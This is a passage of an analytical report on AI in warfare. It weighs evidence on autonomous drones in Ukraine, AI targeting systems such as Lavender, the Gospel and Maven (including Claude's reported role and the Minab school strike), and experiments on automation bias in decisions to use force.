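That June, Ukrainian military intelligence published its analysis of captured V2Us and said they could use AI to search for and select targets. But these early drones also had a mobile-network modem and a Ukrainian SIM card, so an operator could take over and fly one into a target by video. Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* described the drone's ability to navigate under jamming as its main strength, and said its targeting was hard to judge because nobody knew what it had been trained to attack. Armoured vehicles are easy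 to distinguish from most other things, but both armies often use civilian cars near the front, and it is hard to tell from camera images whether a car belongs to soldiers unless someone in uniform gets in.

Because those drones had a modem, it is impossible to tell from the wrecks whether an operator or the software chose the target in a particular attack. V2Us that Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 still had modems, but those from October and November had no modem or other means of communicating with an operator, according to Bondar. The later drones could fly low without satellite navigation, using a laser altimeter and stored terrain data.

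Without a modem, a drone has to follow stored instructions or make its own choices. Bondar concludes that the V2U makes its own choices, because it has recognition software and Ukrainians have observed it picking targets and flying in groups. She writes that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous system. Her caution is reasonable because she could not test a V2U herself and relied on Ukrainian technical analysis, interviews with Ukrainian soldiers and more than 150 Russian channels on the messaging app Telegram.

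Removing the modem had a disadvantage for Russia too. Flash suspected that the early flights were meant to train the drone's AI, which would require the images to get back to the developers, and a one-way drone can't send images without a modem. Russia has also built a reconnaissance version that carries extra batteries instead of a warhead and lands by parachute, and a drone like that could bring images back.

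Bondar's report, published three months before the Zaporizhzhia strike in July, says that Russia kept using the V2U despite civilian casualties. Yet she later described that strike as the first documented case of civilian deaths. Both statements can be true because casualties include the wounded, but whether the July strike counts as the first depends on which attacks have been documented.

### Earlier claims of a first use

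Before the Zaporizhzhia attack, fighting in Libya had also made news as the arrival of killer robots. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya reported that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar a year earlier. The panel listed the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive, among the weapons used. It called the Kargu-2 a lethal autonomous weapon and said such systems could attack without a data link to an operator, a capability it named "fire, forget and find".

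The panel did not say that a drone had hunted down people by itself, although newspapers around the world reported this. It did not identify anyone a Kargu-2 had killed in autonomous mode, or explain how it knew which mode the operators had used. The manufacturer, STM, had advertised autonomous functions, but its chief executive later said that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. Ukrainian investigators say they have the drone's software in the Zaporizhzhia case, but that evidence is missing in the Libyan case, which remains unproven.

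Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a June 2026 report that Ukrainian drones switched to a "Terminator mode" had killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar, west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024. The journal says that, if confirmed, this would be the first publicly reported use of fully autonomous weapons against people in combat, although the UN panel's account of Libya had appeared five years earlier. McAuliffe mentions autonomous Ukrainian quadcopters near Bakhmut, apparently in the same test, but notes reports that they were programmed in advance, so it is unclear whether they selected their own targets.

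Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, has also said that Ukraine tested drones in Crimea that choose targets without contact with a pilot. Nobody has reported deaths from those attacks, and Ukraine does not mass-produce the drone. Russia presumably has some wreckage from these tests, but the public accounts come from Ukraine.

In December 2025, US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, announced a squadron of LUCAS drones that it said were designed to operate autonomously. LUCAS is a cheap one-way attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed. Central Command reported using the drones in combat against Iran in early 2026. But a drone can "operate autonomously" by flying itself to coordinates that a person entered. Central Command did not say that LUCAS chose its own targets, so its statements are evidence only that the United States used pilotless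 attack drones.

### Last-mile autonomy at the front

Drones that choose their own targets are still rare. Last-mile autonomy, in which a drone steers itself to a target a pilot has already chosen, is far more common. Hindustan Times reports that the Russian and Ukrainian armies now both use it routinely. In November 2025, for example, a Ukrainian pilot selected a Russian tank and then lost the link to his drone, which kept going and hit the tank.

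The software can be very simple. On an ordinary Molniya, the operator locks on to a target, and the computer then follows a moving shape that stands out from its background. It does not distinguish a tank from a tractor. This takes little computing power, so Russia can afford to include it on a drone that originally cost about $300. According to Bondar, every mass-produced version now has some function of this kind. In September 2025, Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and 400 Lancets, which cost around $50,000 each.

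A program that follows contrast can also lose its target. Footage from early 2024 showed a Lancet lock on to an armoured vehicle, then swerve at the last moment into a pile of debris. *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025), from the Institute for the Study of War, cites this and several other failures. The institute, a Washington research group that follows the war daily, found in June 2025 that neither side was using AI drones at scale.

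A Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing machine vision for almost two years said the technology was still "raw". It usually worked on fixed-wing drones that flew long distances. Small quadcopters often failed to get close enough to lock on, had trouble with moving targets, and could not recognise a target 500 metres away. Both armies had meanwhile turned to fibre-optic drones, which are also immune to jamming and need no AI.

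A few months earlier, CSIS had published a much more favourable assessment, which reported that Ukrainian drones could recognise and lock on to targets at an average of one kilometre in combat and two kilometres in good conditions. The two accounts may describe different cameras and aircraft, since the manufacturer's complaint was about cheap FPV drones and CSIS covered a range of systems. Both also rely partly on people who make the technology.

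The quadcopters have probably improved since. In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry ran tests in which each drone had to detect a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, lock on and hit it without the pilot touching the controls. Sixteen months earlier, the manufacturer had described that distance as too far for an FPV drone's camera. The test requirement alone doesn't show how many of the drones succeeded.

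Last-mile software also lets people without rare piloting skills fly drones. According to CSIS, learning to use a drone with autonomous features takes between 30 minutes and a day, whereas pilots used to need many hours of practice. This is a modest version of the labour saving that Russell and Aguirre warn about, because an army still needs someone to launch each drone and choose its target.

An army can attack without sending infantry even if none of its weapons are autonomous. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi with dozens of ground robots and FPV drones and no infantry. People operated all of the machines remotely.

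### How much the software improves the hit rate

CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* estimates that autonomous navigation, including software that guides a drone through the last mile, raises the share of drones that successfully engage their targets from around 10–20% to around 70–80%.

If each drone has a probability p of hitting, independently of the others, an attacker needs 1 ÷ p drones per hit on average. To have at least a 90% chance of one or more hits, the attacker needs the smallest whole number n for which 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ is at least 0.9. The costs below are based on $600 for an ordinary Ukrainian FPV drone, plus $150 for a guidance module, which is the starting price of one made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law.

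| Success rate | Average drones per hit | Drones for a 90% chance of a hit | Average drone cost per hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, no module | 10 | 22 | $6,000 |
| 20%, no module | 5 | 11 | $3,000 |
| 70%, with module | 1.4 | 2 | about $1,070 |
| 80%, with module | 1.25 | 2 | about $940 |

CSIS gives similar numbers for the drones themselves. It says each target takes one or two with the software and eight or nine without it. Eight or nine drones per target means a success rate of 11 to 12.5%, near the bottom of CSIS's range. But CSIS also says the software makes success three to four times more likely, which is true only if the starting rate is 20%. From 10%, the improvement would be seven- or eightfold, so the estimate is evidently rough.

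This evidence comes from a study based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. The officials had seen the drones in use, but the manufacturers had a financial interest in reporting good results. CSIS's summary gives no count of flights and no comparison of similar drones attacking similar targets with and without the software. Crews may also save the better drones for clear weather or easy targets, which would make the software look more effective than it is.

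The definition of success also matters. Ukrainian forces expected these drones to strike within a "reasonable radius" of the target, rather than at a particular point on it. That accuracy may be enough against a group of soldiers in the open, but a near miss achieves little against a tank, which a small charge can disable only in certain places.

The success rate also depends on which drones are counted. If a unit launches 100 drones, 60 get close enough to lock on, and 45 of those hit, the success rate is 75% among drones that locked on but 45% among all drones launched. The manufacturer's complaint that quadcopters often failed to get within range suggests that this difference could be large.

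Failures are rarely independent, which weakens the calculation of drones per hit. If fog hides a target from one drone's camera, it will probably hide it from the next one's, so sending a second drone helps much less than the table implies.

The software could be far less effective than CSIS estimates and still be worth buying. The Fourth Law says its module adds 10 to 20% to the cost of a drone and raises hit rates two to five times. If the module adds 20%, a drone that used to hit 15% of the time would have to hit only 18% of the time for the module to pay for itself. An army therefore has good reason to install it on fairly weak evidence, and its decision to do so doesn't prove CSIS's figure of 70 to 80%.

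### How many drones use it

In September 2026, Ukraine's defence ministry said that the number of successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. It also said that a human decides whether to use the technology. The increase could come entirely from launching more of these drones, with no improvement in accuracy. The ministry's statement, as Hindustan Times reports it, gives no starting number, and a tenfold rise from a few dozen strikes would be a small change in a war fought with millions of drones.

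The last clear figures for the share of drones with such software are from 2024. That year Ukraine built nearly two million drones and began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced ones, or about 0.5% of the total. Even if that number had since grown tenfold, to 100,000, it would be about 2% of the 4.5 million FPV drones Ukraine expects to build in 2026. McAuliffe says reliable numbers are not available, but that reports point to a small percentage on both sides.

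The small share fits the Institute for the Study of War's prediction that AI drones would not soon replace ordinary FPV drones, which were cheaper and easier to adapt. But that prediction covered only the months ahead, and the institute's finding that neither side used AI at scale is now out of date for last-mile guidance, though it still holds for drones that choose their own targets. *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026) reports President Zelenskyy's warning that AI could lead decisions on the battlefield as early as next year.

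## Reports from wars on software that recommends targets

Military crews have acted on what a computer showed or recommended since at least the 1980s. In almost all of the cases below, people fired the weapons and the software did not control them. Wreckage gives little evidence of the software's role, because a bomb looks the same whether a person or a program proposed its target. The public knows about these cases from ships' recordings, official inquiries, leaks and company statements, and some of these sources are much more reliable than others.

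### The USS Vincennes and the airliner

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, the ship shot down the airliner with two missiles, killing all 290 people on board.

The ship's Aegis combat system, which combines radar, displays and missile control, had tracked the airliner correctly. The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the system's recordings with the crew's statements. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily along a civilian route and transmitting a civilian identification code. But crew members had told the captain that it was descending towards the ship and had sent a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

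The operator who reported the F-14 code had probably left the ship's code reader aimed at the airport after the airliner took off, so the reader may have picked up the code from a military aircraft on the ground. The inquiry blamed the false reports of a descent on stress and "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the crew expected an attack and unconsciously fitted the data to it. The captain had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire.

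The inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, but the design made the mistake easier. The large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. To find out whether an aircraft was climbing, someone had to compare successive numbers on a small display. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, suggested adding altitude to the large screens. Later analysts proposed another cause: Aegis had changed the airliner's track number, and the old number now belonged to a different aircraft that really was descending.

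Gubrud's description of a crew that relied too heavily on an automated system therefore fits the recordings poorly. Relying on the altitude figures available to them would have given the crew a good reason to hold fire. The machine's record makes the evidence unusually strong, although the Navy was investigating itself. Crowe did not publicly acknowledge until 1992 that the ship had been in Iranian waters.

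### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

The Patriot air-defence system's software classifies each object it tracks, for example as an aircraft or a missile, and shows the crew which ones to attack. On March 23, 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border classified a returning British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars. The crew believed the missile was heading for them and fired, killing Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

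A British Ministry of Defence inquiry, whose findings were published in 2004, found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were too broad and covered many missiles from around the world instead of the few that Iraq might have. The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because of a power fault. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had a limited picture of the airspace. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet once its flight path changed.

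On April 2 another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system mistook the jet for a ballistic missile. According to Scharre's book *Army of None*, a commander had ordered the launchers made ready but did not intend to fire. The system was in automatic mode and launched by itself. In that mode a Patriot is an autonomous weapon, so this case only partly involves software that gives advice.

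The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that the Army had trained Patriot operators to trust the software. This made sense for a heavy missile attack, when operators would have no time to check each track. But Iraq fired few missiles, and the board counted nine Patriot engagements of ballistic missiles, compared with about 41,000 flights by coalition aircraft.

When friendly aircraft outnumber missiles this heavily, a large share of the warnings from even very accurate software will be false. If every flight passed a Patriot radar once and the software mistook only one aircraft in 10,000 for a missile, it would produce about four false alarms alongside nine real missiles, so almost a third of its missile warnings would point to a friendly aircraft. The board recommended giving operators more control, with changes to the software, displays and training.

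### The Gospel

The Vincennes and Patriot crews thought they were defending themselves and had minutes or less to decide. Software that draws up lists of targets for an air campaign works much earlier in the kill chain, and officers could in principle spend hours on each entry.

By mid-December 2023, ten weeks after Hamas's attack of October 7, Israel had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reported the Israeli military's statements that AI was selecting many of these targets in real time, and that a system called the Gospel helped it find fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. The claim about speed is plausible, since Israel struck an average of more than 300 targets a day. Supporting the claim about casualties would require a comparison with similar strikes chosen without the Gospel, which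 the military did not provide.

The Gospel marks buildings that the army says militants use. In testimony excerpted in Longreads' *A Mass Assassination Factory* (2023), a former intelligence officer described the result as a "mass assassination factory" that could generate targets almost automatically. The testimony comes from an investigation by two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call. +972 Magazine's *A mass assassination factory* also blamed the civilian deaths on looser limits on casualties and permission to bomb non-military targets. One source said that the army knew how many civilians its strikes on homes would kill. If so, commanders had accepted many of the deaths in advance, and better software would not have prevented them.

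### How Lavender is said to work

Lavender marks people. The main account is +972 Magazine's *Lavender* (2024), based on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and used AI to generate targets. They described roughly this process:

1. Engineers trained the software on information about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad.
2. The software compared most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents with them, using surveillance data, and gave almost everyone a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant.
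3. Commanders set the score above which a person became a potential target.
4. For suspected junior militants, an officer checked that the target was male, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks.
5. Other software, including a program called "Where's Daddy?", tracked the person and alerted the army when he entered his family's home.
6. After an estimate of civilian casualties, aircraft bombed the house, often with unguided bombs because the army did not want to spend expensive ones on junior men.

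A book by the commander of Israel's signals intelligence unit describes a similar machine without naming Lavender. Its examples of suspicious features include changing phones every few months, changing address often and sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant. The first two are much weaker evidence in wartime, because bombing also causes civilians to move and to lose, share or replace their phones. One officer said a common error occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger.

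According to a source who worked with the team that built Lavender, the training data included data on employees of Gaza's Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers, whom he did not consider militants. The software would then have learned to treat some civilian patterns of communication as suspicious.

### The 37,000, the 10% and the 20 seconds

Three figures from the investigation became famous. Lavender marked about 37,000 people at its peak, an internal check found that it was wrong about 10% of the time, and one officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target.

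The 10% error rate comes from a manual check, about two weeks into the war, of several hundred people whom Lavender had selected. The army then approved general use of the lists. If the sample contained 300 people, sampling error would put the true accuracy between about 87% and 93%, so the sample was large enough. But the army judged affiliation with Hamas by its own definition, which officers described as vague.

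The number of people marked by mistake can't be reliably estimated by taking 10% of 37,000, which gives 3,700. The number of people marked rose and fell with the cut-off score, and officers said they lowered it on days when they ran out of targets. The people this added had lower scores than those already marked, so errors were likely to be more common among them. To take invented error rates, suppose 20,000 people were above a high cut-off with 10% errors, and lowering it added 17,000 with 40% errors. The total would include 8,800 mistakes, or about 24%, so an error rate measured at one cut-off may not hold at a lower one. It is also unknown how many of the marked people the army bombed.

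At 20 seconds each, one person could review all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. Spending 20 minutes on each would take more than 12,000 hours. The short check is attractive because it saves so much time, but a reviewer listening for a man's voice could not tell from it whether the man was a civilian.

Some of the officers defended the system. One said he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Another thought detailed checks were worth an officer's time only for senior commanders.

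The rules about civilian deaths may have mattered more than the error rate. Two sources said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior operative Lavender had marked, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. The 10% error rate would not include a wife and children killed alongside a target whom the software had identified correctly.

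### Israel's denial

The Israeli military (IDF) rejected this account in a statement to the Guardian. It said it uses no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It called the program "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack. It said its directives require analysts to verify each target independently and to assess the expected civilian harm of each strike individually. It also said the clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided.

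The military's denial directly contradicts the officers' testimony about what the software does. Their accounts of human review conflict less, because the military described what its directives require, while the officers described what people did under pressure. Both accounts of review could be accurate if officers broke the directives or commanders treated a very short check as sufficient.

Other evidence supports the officers' claim that Israel had built such software. +972 Magazine obtained a recording of a 2023 lecture by the head of the signals intelligence unit's AI centre, who described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decisions. The military had used the system in May 2021. The lecture came before the war, so it cannot confirm the 20-second reviews.

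The accounts of those reviews, the error rate and the permitted casualties still rest on leaked testimony. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* argues that outsiders cannot fully judge the claims without access to Israel's systems, but that the evidence points to an emphasis on speed over accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools that Israel used in Gaza and found they relied on faulty data and inexact approximations.

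### What Maven takes in and puts out

The Pentagon has been much more open about its main targeting software, the Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017 because its drones recorded far more video than analysts could watch. Google was an early partner but left in 2018 after its employees protested. Palantir then became the main contractor.

Maven puts drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals, documents and other information on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command drew on 179 data sources, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around a possible target. In the Pentagon's demonstrations, a user selects the target, and the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could attack it, based on factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.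 The user can then order the strike and watch the result in the same program.

Before Project Maven, staff had to move information by hand between eight or nine systems, according to the Pentagon's chief AI officer. Drew Cukor, Maven's first director, said that gathering data had taken 97% of the time and analysis only 3%. If software removed all of the gathering, the work could go 33 times as fast without people spending less time thinking about each target, so faster targeting isn't necessarily less careful. But commanders can use the time saved to strike more targets instead of checking each one better.

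| Figure for Maven | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| About 20 people matched the performance of a 2003 targeting cell that had more than 2,000 staff | An assessment of US Army exercises in 2023 and 2024 |
| Image recognition made targeting ten times as fast, and language models added a fivefold gain | An unnamed official at the US agency for satellite imagery and maps, quoted in a book |
| More than 1,000 targets in Iran in 24 hours, ten times what was possible before | CSIS |
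| Preparing lists of proposed targets took minutes instead of hours | Unnamed officials involved in a Pentagon investigation |

The comparison with 2003 comes from an exercise, which involved no real civilians, and its figures measure only staffing and output. Much of the remaining public information about Maven comes from Palantir's documents and demonstrations, which are good evidence of what the program does but not of how accurate it is in war. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed against Iran, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

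### Claude in Venezuela and Iran

Palantir began offering Anthropic's language model Claude on classified networks in November 2024, and CSIS says that Claude has supplied Maven's language-model functions. These include answering questions in plain English, summarising documents, finding patterns in thousands of image detections and proposing courses of action, none of which requires Claude to control a weapon.

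According to press reports, the US military used Claude, through an unidentified Palantir system, in the 2026 operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The reports give little detail about what Claude did. Albergotti, in Semafor, mentions Maduro as an example of the moving targets that military AI mostly helps to find, but this does not show that Claude located Maduro.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. Senior US officials said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons for them, according to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026), a Washington Post investigation carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reports that Maven suggested targets during the planning, supplied their coordinates and ranked them. Two unnamed people said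 that Maven and Claude together had sped up the campaign.

*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a smaller role for Claude, in which it scanned and summarised documents while other parts of Maven suggested targets. The two accounts are compatible, because a statement that Maven and Claude together ranked targets doesn't specify which of them did the ranking. Anthropic and Palantir declined to comment to the Post. Anthropic's lawyers referred to Claude's use in Iran in a lawsuit over the company's dispute with the Pentagon, but they cited media reports, so the filing is not independent confirmation.

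Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, confirmed that his forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to sort data, and said that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot. His statement gives the official policy on human approval, but not how long anyone spent on a particular approval.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The school stood on land that was once part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that walls separated it from the compound by about 2016 and that it had a playground by 2017.

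Within two weeks, a preliminary military investigation indicated that officers at Central Command had created the coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to a New York Times report relayed by Futurism. The agency keeps a database of thousands of potential targets, and a designated office must keep each entry up to date. A former senior defence official told the Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, and warned against assuming that AI was involved.

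Albergotti went further in March and reported that people were to blame, and that AI would probably not have made this error. Analysts had missed changes in satellite images that software could have compared, and a simple internet search would have found the school. His sources, former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, described how the process normally works, so they could not rule out a role for Maven in this strike.

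*Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a later Bloomberg report published in the Los Angeles Times, gives a more complicated account from officials with direct knowledge of the Pentagon's full investigation. The site, still classified as a Revolutionary Guard facility, was entered into Maven with other potential targets, and Maven recommended it as one of the targets for the first day. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why those staff expected this. This resembles automation bias, except that the staff trusted the software to do a check that nobody had shown it did.

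An analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team went from ten people to one. No one from these teams reviewed the school before the strike. The officials did not know whether a review would have caught the mistake.

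Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has an interest in that conclusion. After the strike, Palantir added a function to Maven that re-examines the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work said the function had already caught some anomalies. This supports Albergotti's view that software could have helped to prevent the strike, but the version in use that day apparently lacked this function.

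The public evidence therefore supports only the claim that Maven processed and recommended a target whose classification was years out of date. The officials' account is leaked testimony about an official inquiry, which is stronger evidence than outside speculation but weaker than the inquiry's report. It does not show that an AI model identified the school as a military site or that Claude had any part in choosing it. The Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran* likewise notes, citing the New York Times, that the military did not necessarily use the Claude-powered system for this attack.

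In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks in two strikes, one of them in Minab, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. The mission also found that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that this failure "went beyond negligence", the Los Angeles Times reported. The duty to check applied regardless of how the school got onto the list.

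### Software, data, rules and pace

Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI did not necessarily create the faulty intelligence about Minab, but turned it into a decision faster and left less opportunity to check it. A simple formula shows why it is then so hard to say what caused the harm:

wrong strikes = targets × share with bad information × share of those mistakes that reviewers miss

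Suppose an air force attacks 100 targets a day, 2% of its target files are wrong, and reviewers miss a tenth of the mistakes. It will hit a wrong target about once every five days. If software lets it attack 1,000 targets a day, and the hurry makes reviewers miss half of the mistakes, it will hit ten wrong targets a day. That is 50 times as many, even though the same percentage of files are wrong and the software has never misidentified anything. The larger number of targets multiplies the errors by ten and the weaker checking multiplies them by five, so nobody can assign a fixed share of the deaths to either.

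Commanders also choose how to use the speed. The Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first day, and Maven made that possible with far fewer staff. A list limited to the older capacity of about 100 targets might still have included a naval compound, since Central Command considered the Guard's navy a high priority. Reviewers would have had more time for each site on a smaller list, but they could still have approved the same outdated file.

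The formula counts only strikes on the wrong target. In Gaza, if the officers' testimony is right, the army also accepted many civilian deaths in strikes on men it had identified correctly. More accurate software would reduce deaths from mistaken strikes but not from these. Stricter limits on civilian casualties would reduce both.

Telling these causes apart in a real case requires the system's records, including what was on the screen, what score or ranking the software gave and how long someone looked at it. The Navy published its report on the Vincennes within seven weeks and included a reconstruction based on the ship's recordings. More than seven months after Minab, Pentagon officials planned to withhold their nearly finished report until at least after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

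## Experiments on machine advice and decisions to use force

After a real strike, investigators can rarely tell what an officer would have decided without the software. Experimenters can find out by asking people for a decision before and after the advice. They also know when the advice is wrong. But their subjects know that nobody will die, and most have never served in an army.

Other researchers have tested the advice itself by having language models run imaginary countries in a crisis or answer questions on the law of war.

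### Random advice about drone targets

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two experiments, one with 135 people at a university and one with 423 people online. Each participant played 12 rounds of a simulated drone mission:

1. Eight images flashed up for 0.65 seconds each, half of them with a symbol for enemies and half with a symbol for civilians.
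2. One image came back without its symbol. The participant had to remember which symbol it had carried and rate their own confidence.
3. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer, at random.
4. The participant answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The robot was scripted to say that it could be wrong, and participants never learned whether they had been right.

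When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second, but they almost never did so when it agreed. Accuracy fell from 72.1% before the advice to 53.8% after a disagreement in the first experiment, and from 65.0% to 41.3%, worse than chance, in the second. Participants reversed their answer less often when it was right. They also did so less often when they had identified the target as civilian, which shows some reluctance to kill.

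The robot's appearance made little difference. A life-sized humanoid in the room had no more influence than the same robot projected on a screen. The online experiment compared an animated humanoid with a plain text box, which is closer to how military software usually looks. Participants reversed their judgments 67.9% of the time with the humanoid and 65.1% of the time with the text box.

Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust. The advice made people less accurate, but accepting it was not necessarily foolish. Participants were only about 55% confident in their first answers, and those in the online experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. They could judge its accuracy only by how often it disagreed with them. If its mistakes were independent of theirs, a robot that was right 90% of the time would disagree with a person who was right 72% of the time in about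 four rounds out of 12. The random robot disagreed in about six, a difference few people would notice.

The experiments therefore show how people respond to an adviser whose accuracy they can't check. They don't show that people trust machines more than they trust other people, because there was no human adviser for comparison. The task was also a memory test, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that it doesn't resemble real military targeting. An officer can usually look at the image again or ask for another.

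### Experience with AI

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a much larger study, compared AI advice with human advice. Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to judge from the shape of the wings and tail whether aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 7 or 10 seconds in each of ten rounds to identify a partly hidden aircraft.

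In most rounds, an adviser then made a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and participants could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in training.

Participants changed 23% of their answers. This rate includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with them, so it isn't directly comparable with the much higher rates in the drone experiments. Random advice contradicts about half of all answers, so if participants rarely changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, they changed a little under half of the answers it contradicted.

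People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to change their answers after AI advice. Horowitz and Kahn combined each person's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and use of it into one index. The rate of changed answers was about 20% at the bottom of the index, peaked at 25% for people with a moderate background, and fell to 16% at the top. The researchers compare this with the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. The result for the highest index scores is the least certain, because few people scored that high. Only 25 of the 9,000 people answered both knowledge questions correctly.

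Half of the advice was right, so changing an answer could correct a mistake. Among people who had done badly in the practice rounds, the share of changes that turned a wrong answer into a right one rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. This background seems to have made them better at telling good advice from bad, as well as more cautious.

People changed their answers most often when a well-tested human analyst advised them, but when the adviser was still in training, they followed the AI more often than the human.

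### Future officers

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which a careful person could see the right answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, the cadets switched to the wrong answer in an estimated 8.3% of cases, and the civilians in an estimated 18.2%.

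The cadets also followed an adviser described as well tested nearly twice as often as one described as still in training, while the description made little difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues think that military and AI training may explain this, but they say they can't prove it. The cadets were already better at the task, scoring 77% in practice compared with 52% for the civilians. Adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap between the groups. However, the civilians had taken the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot and seen it make mistakes. The study is therefore stronger evidence that these cadets resisted bad advice than that they learned to do so at West Point.

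Rejecting good advice is also dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes as an example, because the crew overrode correct information from their own system. In the experiment, cadets and civilians both failed to follow correct AI advice in about 45% of the rounds. That figure is hard to interpret, because only about half of the rounds contained correct advice. Taken literally, it would mean that people rejected nine tenths of the correct advice. It probably includes people whose first answer was already right and who had nothing to change.

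The test could not measure errors of omission, in which someone overlooks a problem because the machine gave no warning. The staff who reportedly expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence before the Minab strike may have made this kind of error.

Kahn and colleagues describe their study as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The cadets were about 23 years old on average and had not yet become officers. The researchers want to repeat the test with sergeants and with mid- and late-career officers. Years of command might make officers more willing to overrule the software, but older officers may also have less experience with AI, and the cadets' results don't show which matters more.

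### Advice about whose lives to save

Unlike the aircraft test, many decisions about force have no right answer. For *Robots in the moral loop* (2025), Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues had 62 US military cadets work for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot assistant and 21 with a human one. The cadets then had to choose between saving soldiers and saving civilians in an imaginary war. Saving all the civilians would result in about 6 million deaths in total, and saving all the soldiers in about 4 million. The cadets could also choose one of three compromises between these two options.

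After the assistant recommended minimising total deaths, 30 of the 62 cadets changed their choice. The robot persuaded 49% of cadets and the human 48%. The assistant then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. Sixteen of the 30 returned to their original choice.

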